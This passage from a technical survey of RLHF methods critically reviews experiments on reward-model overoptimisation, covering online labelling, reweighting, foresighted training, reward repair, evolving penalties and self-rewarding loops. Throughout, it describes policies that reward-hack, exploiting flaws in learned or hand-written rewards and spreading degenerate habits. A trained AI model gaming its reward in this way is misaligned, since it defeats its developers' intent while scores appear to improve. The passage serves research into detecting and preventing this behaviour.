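With the same number of labels, periodic and online training both did much better than offline training. Offline and periodic training used the same prompts but differed in which policy wrote the answers. Offline training had some protection against overoptimisation because the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a separate set of test prompts, so its worse results are unlikely to come only from training the policy for too long.

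Periodic training retrained both models every 25,600 comparisons, for about eight rounds in all. In online training, the policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, the simulator compared two of them, and the reward model took one small training step per batch. The policy then trained on pairs of answers, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16.

Earlier online methods would improve for a while and then lose performance, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate helped, but both left the policy worse than it could have been. Their own solution was to add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that tells the policy how much to reinforce answer $y$ when it is paired with $y'$:

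$$s(y, y') = P_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Here $P_\phi$ is the reward model's predicted preference probability. The policy trains on each pair in both orders, so without the nudge the push towards one answer equals the push away from the other. If $P_\phi$ is 0.7, the two signals are 0.2 and −0.2, and a nudge of 0.05 would change them to 0.25 and −0.15.

Adding a constant to every reward normally has no effect on average, because a policy cannot make every possible answer more probable. But the policy sampled from only the five most probable tokens at each step, so the constant raises, on average, the total probability of those five at the expense of all the others. This may prevent tanking by stopping the policy from drifting towards unlikely tokens. This explanation is an inference from the update rule, and it ignores the additional effect of choosing some pairs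 for their extreme scores.

Using a separate reward model also helped. The best method that updated the policy directly from the comparisons did somewhat better than offline training, but it was not competitive with the online method that used a reward model.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The most efficient version of online training also chose which of the 16 answers to compare. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, which increased the model's size by less than 5%. Each network combined a fixed random part with a part trained on the labels. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where the data determine the preference, and the random parts make them differ elsewhere. Of the 120 possible pairs of answers, the method sent the simulator the pair whose predicted preference probability varied most across the networks.

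In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The method would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." Selecting pairs this way should become more useful in later rounds, as a policy's answers become more alike. It also makes the labelled pairs harder than average, so ranking accuracy on them would underestimate on-policy accuracy.

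This method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. This more than tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of the online schedule, the nudge and the choice of pairs, and it is relative to offline training only. Periodic training still uses the starting policy's answers for its first 25,600 labels, so it has not completed a round at 20,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving, with 1 million labels doing the work of 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

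$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts. It also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levelled off below that, as the argument about misspecified reward models suggests it might, no number of labels would let it catch up. If the online method levelled off, the saving could be much smaller than projected.

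The same simulator provided the labels and judged the results, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would get a higher win rate. Asghari and colleagues report win rates but no reward-model accuracy, so their results do not show whether fresh labels made the reward model better at ranking answers, or whether frequent updates mainly kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

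Choosing pairs by disagreement helps most if disagreement indicates where the reward model is wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested this with five preference models trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback, using a language model as the annotator. They sorted 37,614 held-out pairs by how much the five models disagreed. The models' average prediction matched the annotator's choice on 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement, but on 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

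Disagreement among the five models still predicted errors only moderately well. The models disagreed more on a randomly chosen error than on a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. The 10% of pairs with the most disagreement contained only about a sixth of the errors, so the five models were often wrong together.

Formenti and colleagues also trained two policies to search for errors. One wrote an answer, and the other wrote a second answer designed to make the preference models disagree. High-disagreement errors rose from 4.4% to 9.6% of all the pairs the policies wrote. But developers pay for each label, and the search found fewer errors per label. The models were wrong on 29.7% of the trained policies' high-disagreement pairs, compared with roughly 44% of the untrained policies'. Choosing among ordinary answers, as Asghari and colleagues did, seems the better use of a labelling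 budget. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so their accuracy figures apply to frozen models.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of fresh comparisons without collecting any. They trained the policy on 100,000 of its own answers, retrained the reward model on the original comparisons, and repeated the process. The retraining used importance weights that favoured pairs the latest policy was likely to generate. Each stage continued from the latest policy and measured the KL penalty relative to it.

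The researchers tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and on a version of AlpacaFarm limited to short prompts and answers. They used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold model, first to label 278,496 pairs of the starting policy's answers and later to measure how often the trained policy's answers beat the dataset's reference answers.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
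|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large on summarisation and small on AlpacaFarm. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The method also worked when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, with win rates rising from 57.0% to 62.9% and then 70.4%. Three stages took about 19% longer than ordinary training.

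Most of this improvement may come from moving the KL reference to the latest policy rather than from the weights. In a separate single-seed test on summarisation, ordinary training scored 59.6% and the full two-stage method scored 68.6%. Moving only the KL reference, while keeping the original reward model, scored 67.5%. The 1.1-point gap between this and the full method is smaller than the usual variation between seeds. With three stages, the full method reached 71.7%.

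The weights themselves were almost equal. Large importance weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues shrank them to

$$w' = \left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{0.9\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{new}}}\right)^{0.001}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities that the starting policy and the latest policy write the two answers in a pair. The fraction can never exceed 10, so no weight can exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{50}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.95.

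With weights this similar, the second reward model is much like one retrained on the same data without weights. Retraining without weights could still help, because a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model's accidental errors may not be able to exploit another's. Ackermann and colleagues tried exponents from 0.001 to 0.03, and all did better than ordinary training. Testing an exponent of zero, which gives every pair the same weight, would show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

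They measured ranking accuracy only in a small illustrative experiment. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model was a network with just four hidden units. The reward model was accurate at first on pairs from the policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward began to fall too. Retraining with importance weights made the reward model more accurate near the latest policy, and after three stages the policy came close to the best possible reward. This is direct evidence that a frozen reward model's on-policy accuracy can fall and that retraining can restore it. However, this experiment used the full importance weights, which the language-model experiments could not use.

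Ackermann and colleagues got higher gold scores with stages of 100,000 answers than when they retrained the reward model more often. PPO relies on a second network that predicts future reward, and they reset this network whenever they replaced the reward model. It stayed inaccurate for roughly the next 20,000 answers, so much of each short stage went to poor updates. Asghari and colleagues' online training with Gemma worked well with updates after every 64 comparisons. They adjusted the existing reward model gradually, and their update rule did not use a network that predicts future reward. The best interval between updates therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on how fast the reward model goes out of date.

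### Foresighted policy optimisation

Gauthier and colleagues kept the usual schedule but changed what the policy maximises. Their foresighted policy optimisation adds a correction for the effect of the policy's answers on the next reward model. The full correction, derived earlier, is too expensive to compute for a language model. Their simpler version looks at one answer $y$ and a comparison answer $y'$:

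$$R(x, y, y') = -\left[P_\phi(y \succ y') - P^*(y \succ y')\right]\,\nabla_\phi r(x,y) \cdot \nabla_\phi\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right]$$

The first bracket is the reward model's overconfidence, the amount by which its predicted preference for $y$ exceeds the true preference, $P^*$. The product of gradients measures how much training on this pair would change the score of $y$. As in the earlier squared-error version, the correction generally penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones.

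The first test of foresighted training used the ten-dimensional simulation described earlier. Ordinary iterative training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while foresighted training settled on it. In a second simulation with 50 dimensions, only three of which affected utility, ordinary training increasingly exploited the other 47, while foresighted training mostly avoided doing so.

These simulations give the foresighted policy an unfair advantage. They use the squared-error correction, which contains the true utility $U$, so the policy can climb towards the peak partly by following $U$, while the ordinary policy uses only the reward model. A fairer comparison would give both policies the same information about $U$.

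The Llama experiment described earlier addressed this by including a version that needs no true preferences. It estimates the reward model's overconfidence from its latest update. If the update reduced the score difference between $y$ and $y'$, the reward model was probably too confident in $y$. With $m_t$ for the score difference after the update and $m_{t-1}$ for the difference before it, the estimate is

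$$\hat\delta = -\frac{m_t - m_{t-1}}{\left\|\nabla_\phi m_t\right\|^2}$$

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The estimate had the right sign for 93% of candidate answers.

In each round, the policy generated eight answers to one prompt, and training made the answer with the highest corrected score more probable, whereas ordinary training used the uncorrected score. Because the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, the product of gradients reduces to $h(y)\cdot(h(y) - h(y'))$, where $h(y)$ is the fixed list of features that this layer receives. The correction therefore cannot account for how retraining the whole reward model would change its representation of answers.

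On TruthfulQA, excluding ties, foresighted training beat ordinary training in 63.2% of comparisons when the correction used the simulated annotator's preferences, and in 54.6% when it used the estimate. The second result is weak because almost half of those comparisons were ties and each method had only one training run. The version that used the annotator's preferences also beat the estimate-based version by slightly more (446 to 232) than it beat ordinary training (440 to 256), so the estimate-based version did no better than ordinary training against the same opponent.

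The choice of annotator also complicates the stronger result. The frozen Llama copy favored answers whose tokens it assigned higher probability. Using it during answer selection may therefore have kept the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would. The experiment did not include an ordinary policy with such a penalty for comparison. Gauthier and colleagues also did not measure the reward models' ranking accuracy.

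### Repairing a hand-written reward

All of the experiments above learn the reward from comparisons. In many control problems, an expert can instead write down a reward that is mostly right but has a fault that the policy exploits. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied four simulated tasks of this kind:

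| Task | Fault in the written reward | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars cannot join |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Never waters all the tomatoes |

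The method keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and a fixed reference policy's, and refits $g$ to all the preferences collected so far. The reference policy does not have to be good, since it serves as a contrast that exposes faults in the reward.

Comparisons alone do not determine the correction. Suppose that the written reward gives 10 points to a run in which cars block the slip road and 6 to an ordinary run, and the annotator prefers the ordinary run. Taking 5 points from the first or adding 5 to the second would both put them in the right order. Adding points, however, would also reward whatever mediocre driving the ordinary run contained. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore use the loss

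$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\right] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_w)^2\right]$$

where $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual comparison loss, and $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ are the preferred and rejected runs. The second term discourages any correction on pairs that the written reward already orders correctly. On pairs that it gets wrong, the last term discourages changes to the preferred run, so the correction falls mainly on the rejected one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over the rounds, which allows later data to override these assumptions.

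The experiments used noisy labels simulated from the true reward, with three random seeds per method. After two corrections, the repaired reward produced much better policies than every alternative in three of the four tasks, and in the traffic task it matched learning a reward from scratch. No alternative significantly outperformed it at any point after the first round of preferences. Without the two extra terms in the loss, the policies were worse and less stable. Longer training against the repaired reward eventually made the insulin policy worse, so repair did not remove overoptimisation entirely.

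Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a corrected reward that agrees with all of them. The guarantee is modest, because a policy can meet it without improving. Ordinary training did so in the earlier worked example where every pair included an old answer.

Their main comparisons cover the policies' true reward but not the ranking accuracy of the corrected reward. None of the policies was a language model, and the method needs a written reward to start from. Its most useful idea for RLHF may be choosing which score to change, because ordinary reward-model training can also correct an overrated answer by raising the scores of mediocre ones.

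### Penalties that change during training

A developer who has only a learned reward model can still correct it while the policy trains. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did this with a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, with their scores, and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model appears to encourage. It can write one new penalty each time. A smaller language model then checks every answer for each habit on the current list, and the training reward becomes

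$$r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x, y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled answers show the habit any longer. The reward model itself stays frozen.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, writing a counsellor's next reply to a patient and writing short stories. The reward model for the counselling task was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. They estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories.

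| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone led to overoptimisation in both tasks. Adding penalties led to a higher peak and a smaller decline. GLM 5.2 had listed the habits that the penalised policy was trained to avoid, and it also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores might have favoured that policy. But scores from a different judge, Kimi-K3, showed a similar advantage, averaging 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without them over the same late steps.

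Without penalties, the policy's answers became narrower. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic". One such reply or story is harmless, so an annotator comparing two answers to a single prompt has little reason to object, even when the habit has spread to most of the policy's answers.

Habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of story training, 59% of reasoning texts named the Reddit forum the prompts came from, up from 1%.

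Baldo and colleagues then tested whether retraining the reward model would fix the problem. They paired counselling replies from the training runs, matching replies that showed a listed habit with replies to the same conversation that did not. This produced about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000. The reward model's accuracy on its test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The policy's new habits were mostly different from the old ones.

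The accuracy figures come from one test set, so they do not show how well either reward model ranked the later policy's replies. The new reward model could have become much better at ranking replies with the old habits but still ranked replies with the new ones poorly. Nevertheless, the experiment measured accuracy before and after retraining with a real language model, which the studies of schedules, reweighting and foresighted training did not. It shows that overoptimisation can continue while accuracy on a fixed test set stays nearly constant.

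It is weaker evidence about retraining in general. The preferred reply in each new pair had to be free of the listed habits and score in the top quarter according to the original reward model; psychologists did not label these pairs. The new data therefore corrected the listed errors but could pass on any others that the original model made. The reward model was also retrained only once, then frozen again for a full training run. In the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues, retraining did not clearly suppress a single bad habit until the fifth round.

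## Experiments in which models supply the labels

Collecting new human comparisons in every round is slow and expensive, so researchers have let models supply the labels, including the model that then trains on them. If this worked well, a reward model could stay accurate as the policy changes without further human labeling. But a reward model that trains on its own labels may relearn its mistakes.

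### Early results, round by round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. An earlier version of the model had generated the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and gave each one three scores out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a training pair for DPO.

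This procedure gave the model no new examples of judging after the start. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added such examples in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. Their model, based on Llama 3 8B, judged each answer 11 times, then compared pairs of its own judgements and chose the more accurate one in each pair. They used DPO to train the model on these choices and on pairs of answers.

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained only a judge, and the way they built each pair of answers determined its label. A language model answered a prompt, then wrote a similar but different prompt and answered that too. The second answer counted as the worse answer to the original prompt. The judge, based on Llama 3 70B, wrote 15 judgements of each pair, and the researchers kept one that picked the first answer. In each round, they started again from the original Llama model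 and trained it on the judgements they had kept.

The table counts only rounds of training on model-supplied labels. RewardBench is a fixed benchmark of answer pairs, and the other tests measure agreement with people.

| Judge and test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% | | | |
| Wu and colleagues, human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% | |
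| Same, without judge training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% | |
| Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, human preferences (MT-Bench) | 77.8% | 79.0% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| Same judge, RewardBench | 75.4% | 83.9% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% | 88.3% |

In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, most of the gain in judging accuracy came from human data. The human-checked judging examples raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelling then added 3 points. The test set held roughly 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The test is also weak evidence of on-policy accuracy, because people wrote all the test answers, while the model's own answers more than doubled in average length over the same rounds. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off.

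The accuracy of the judge trained by Wu and colleagues peaked in the second round and then fell back to about its starting level. They had stopped training it on judgements after that round because its comparisons had become biased. When two judgements gave different scores, the model preferred the higher-scoring one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Even so, the policy improved in every round. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for answer length, rose from 27.9% after round 1 to 39.4% after round 4.

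The judge trained by Wang, Kulikov and colleagues gained 13 points on RewardBench but only 1 point in agreement with people on MT-Bench. Its score on a third test, based on human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, rose from 65.5% to 71.4% in round 4 and then slipped to 71.0%. The researchers found that training pairs mostly helped on benchmark categories that resembled them, which may explain why the gains differ so much. Their pairs teach a judge to notice when an answer addresses the wrong question, but contain less information about which of two relevant answers is better.

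### When self-labelling can improve accuracy

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, applied self-labelling to an ordinary reward model. They trained it on 15% of a dataset's labels, had it score the remaining pairs, retrained it on its most confident predictions, and repeated the process. Across four datasets and three base models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, a Llama 3 8B reward model improved from 56.9% to 68.6%, close to the 70.5% it reached when trained on all the human labels.

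The first loop produced most of the gain, adding an average of 4.5 points. The second loop helped least, and on one dataset it made a 13-billion-parameter model worse. To teach finer distinctions, the researchers then selected pairs by the gap in predicted quality between the two answers, and accuracy rose again. Self-labelling added only 1.8 points on Stack Overflow questions, where a Llama 3 8B model was already as accurate with 15% of the labels as with all of them.

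Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls if the first reward model is right more than half the time, both overall and on its confident predictions. These conditions are too weak for that conclusion. If a reward model orders 70% of pairs correctly and its mistakes are scattered at random, only the correct labels follow a pattern, so a retrained model can learn that pattern and become more accurate than its labels. But if the reward model always prefers the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, its labels fit the rule "longer is better" perfectly. The retrained model learns the same rule and is again right 70% of the time. Selecting confident predictions does not help, because the model is most confident where the lengths differ most.

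Self-labelling can therefore remove accidental errors and spread what a model already knows to new cases, but it tends to preserve systematic errors. An extreme version of the loop makes this clear. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current policy gives it. Training then aims to make the change in log-probability differ between two answers by as much as their current log-probabilities do. If training reaches this target exactly, the result is

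$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^2$$

An answer that starts out twice as probable as another becomes 4 times as probable after one round, 16 times after two and 256 times after three. The order of the answers never changes. The policy improves if its most probable answer is usually the right one, and otherwise it settles on a wrong answer.

Results on mathematics fit this account. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly there. Yuan and colleagues also saw smaller gains on mathematics and reasoning, and concluded that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

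Huang and colleagues took all their answers and test pairs from the original datasets, not from a policy being trained. Their results therefore show that a reward model can fill in missing labels for familiar kinds of answer, which is easier than labeling answers from a policy that keeps changing.

### Mutual-Taught: counting the newer answer as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, retrain the reward model on answers from the changing policy. They used a Llama 3 8B policy, an 8-billion-parameter reward model and about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The method works as follows:

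1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. DPO trains the policy to prefer a high-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.
2. The reward model compares answers from several checkpoints with the previous policy's answers. The checkpoint with the highest win rate becomes the new policy, and the loop stops if that rate is below 60%.
3. The old and new policies both answer a separate set of prompts. The researchers label the new policy's answer as the better one.
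4. They discard a pair if the reward model scores the old answer higher by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
5. They retrain the original reward model on the remaining pairs, mixed with pairs that it had labelled itself.

Step 3 assumes that the policy has improved, which is true only if the reward model was right. In the ideal case, the new labels contain nothing that the reward model did not already encode. Suppose that policy training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the penalty measured from the old policy, so that $\pi_{\text{new}} \propto \pi_{\text{old}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the odds that $a$ came from the new policy and $b$ from the old one, instead of the reverse, are

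$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} = e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores of $r/\beta$. With unlimited data and no filtering, retraining would return the old reward model with its scores divided by $\beta$, so all its rankings, including the wrong ones, would stay the same.

An invented example shows how an error can persist. Suppose the reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment, and policy training raises the share of such answers from 10% to 40%. In 36% of the new pairs, only the new answer opens with a compliment, and in 6% only the old one does. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to give compliments a bonus of $\log 6$, or about 1.8 points. Labels from annotators who did not care about compliments would produce no bonus. In the simulations of alignment collapse described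 earlier, true labels could at least correct an overestimate after the policy had exploited it, but these labels reinforce the overestimate.

Real training departs from the ideal case, and this leaves room for improvement. The policy is a separate network with its own knowledge, so it may generalise from one set of prompts to another better than the reward model does. The RewardBench results are consistent with this:

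| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Iteration 1 | 98.3 | 63.9 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 85.8 |
| Iteration 2 | 98.2 | 66.3 | 87.8 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

The whole gain came from reasoning, and the average of the other three categories did not change. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy, which was already strong at reasoning and so supplied better training pairs for that category. They then ran a second round on the same prompts, using the first round's models to generate the training data but training both new models from the originals to avoid overfitting. Both improved further, and the final reward model scored higher than GPT-4o's 86.7.

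The policy also benefited, with its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rising from 23.1% to 54.1%. Iterated DPO with the original reward model frozen reached 47.2%, although it used more prompts to train the policy. Some of the difference may come from choosing the best checkpoint, which improved the policy in a separate test.

The researchers also varied the data used to retrain the reward model. When they used only the pairs that the original reward model had labelled, RewardBench accuracy did not fall significantly, but the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder prompts. When they used only the old-against-new pairs, RewardBench accuracy fell slightly and the policy's scores dropped less. Stricter filtering produced a similar mismatch, slightly raising RewardBench scores but lowering the policy's scores on AlpacaEval 2.

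More updates eventually made the policy worse. When Shi and colleagues divided the policy's prompts among four iterations, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9%, before falling to 40.3%. In the fourth iteration, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers 57.7% of the time. Labelling those answers as better would have taught the reward model to prefer a policy that scored lower on the benchmark. The 60% threshold stopped the loop before this happened, but they tested it on only this one run.

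### SAVE: labels from the reward model's own scores

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model at every step of policy training. Their method, SAVE, adds a small component to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. This prediction, called the anchor, divides good answers from bad ones:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
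2. The method subtracts the anchor from each answer's score and ignores answers close to zero. At first, an answer must be at least 1.1 points from the anchor to count. This margin shrinks to zero halfway through training.
3. If a prompt has answers on both sides of the anchor, training pushes the scores above it up and those below it down.
4. The anchor moves towards the new average score.
5. The updated reward model scores the same answers again, and the policy trains on the new scores.

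The researchers started with a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and compared SAVE with two other ways to continue its training. One used existing comparisons from UltraFeedback. The other paired the policy's highest- and lowest-scoring answers and applied the usual comparison loss. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Original | Existing data | Highest against lowest | SAVE |
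|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.0 | 93.1 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 76.1 |
| RM-Bench | 80.0 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| PPE Preference | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.7 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.2 |
| JudgeBench | 69.2 | 70.0 | 67.7 | 71.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 77.3 |

SAVE ranked first on all six benchmarks, but its average gain was only 1.3 points. With a smaller Qwen2.5 policy, the gain was 0.7 points, and accuracy on PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human preferences, fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.

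The anchor may explain why SAVE did better than pairing the extremes. In one example, the policy gave two correct answers for the topic of a passage, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.47 and 7.72. Pairing the extremes teaches the reward model to widen this meaningless gap. The anchor was 5.38, so SAVE counted both answers as good, and its loss also pulls the scores of good answers closer together. This reduces the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues described.

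The labels still come entirely from the reward model. If it overrates an answer enough to put it above the anchor, training widens the gap between that answer's score and the scores of answers below the anchor. The researchers argue that policy training naturally produces useful examples, because it finds answers that the reward model misjudges. Their proof assumes that the reward model's training loss rises with such errors. But that loss depends only on the model's own scores, so a badly overrated answer can have a low loss.

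The evidence that a changing policy helps is also weak. With the Qwen3 policy frozen, SAVE still averaged 76.5%, only 0.8 points lower than with a changing policy. About two thirds of that difference came from JudgeBench, where the result was not stable. With two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, SAVE scored 69.4% and 68.3% on JudgeBench, close to the original 69.2%.

When the researchers replaced SAVE's learned anchor with the actual average score of the 16 answers, mean accuracy across the benchmarks fell to 68.6%, more than 7 points below the original reward model. A likely reason is that some answers almost always score above their own average and some below it, even when all 16 are equally good, so the reward model trains on meaningless differences. The learned anchor can fall above or below all 16 scores, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

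Training against the improved reward model produced better policies. Ordinary training against the original reward model gave a length-corrected win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and training a fresh policy against the final SAVE reward model gave 54.2%. A language model judged these comparisons, and Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would be stronger evidence.

### Outside anchors and on-policy tests

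All these methods rely on some information from outside the loop, but most receive it only at the start:

| Method | What decides the label | Information from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | The model's own scores | Human-written answers and human rankings, before round 1 |
| Meta-Rewarding | The model's own scores and comparisons of judgements | Human rankings, before round 1 |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | How the researchers built the pair | The rule for building pairs, in every round |
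| Self-Evolved Reward Learning | The reward model's confident predictions | 15% of the dataset's labels, before the first loop |
| Mutual-Taught | Which policy is newer | The original reward model, where each retraining starts |
| SAVE | Whether the score is above the anchor | The original reward model, at the start only |

In Self-Taught Evaluators, a mistaken judge cannot change a label. If all 15 judgements of a pair are wrong, the pair is left out of that round's training. However, the labels cover only the kind of fault that the researchers know how to create. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) extends this approach to models that work with images. It inserts deliberate errors into open-ended answers and uses majority votes for questions with fixed answers. Majority votes are less reliable than inserted errors because they produce a wrong label whenever the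 model usually gives the same wrong answer.

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that when one model produces both the answers and the rewards, it is hard to ensure that the rewards are accurate. It describes CREAM, a method that uses consistency between iterations to avoid learning from unreliable preferences. This can detect a judgement that changes from one round to the next, but not a mistake that the model repeats in every round.

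Fixed benchmarks cannot show whether self-labelling keeps a reward model accurate on the newest policy's answers. Wu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing their judge on 170 pairs of answers written by the original Llama model and measuring its agreement with GPT-4. Agreement was 51.5% before self-labelling and 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4% after the four rounds. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost 4 points, and the answers came from the first policy rather than the newest.

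In a more direct test, Shi and colleagues had the policy from their second iteration answer 2,000 new prompts. The original and retrained reward models each picked the best answer to every prompt, and GPT-4 compared the retrained models' picks with the original's. The second retrained model had a higher win rate against the original than the first retrained model did. This suggests that retraining helped on the newest policy's answers even without new human labels, although the test covers only each model's top choice and uses GPT-4's preferences as the standard.

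## Laboratory records with human annotators

Human annotators add new information in every round, which most self-labelling methods do not. Four detailed records of training loops with human annotators come from two OpenAI projects, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2. They date from 2019 to 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now, but the practical difficulty they describe remains. According to Lambert, the two main challenges with preference data are the cost and complexity of collecting it and the need to collect it on answers from the model being trained.

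### Online and offline labels at OpenAI

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and the other two involved summarising Reddit posts or news articles. Annotators from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four answers to each prompt.

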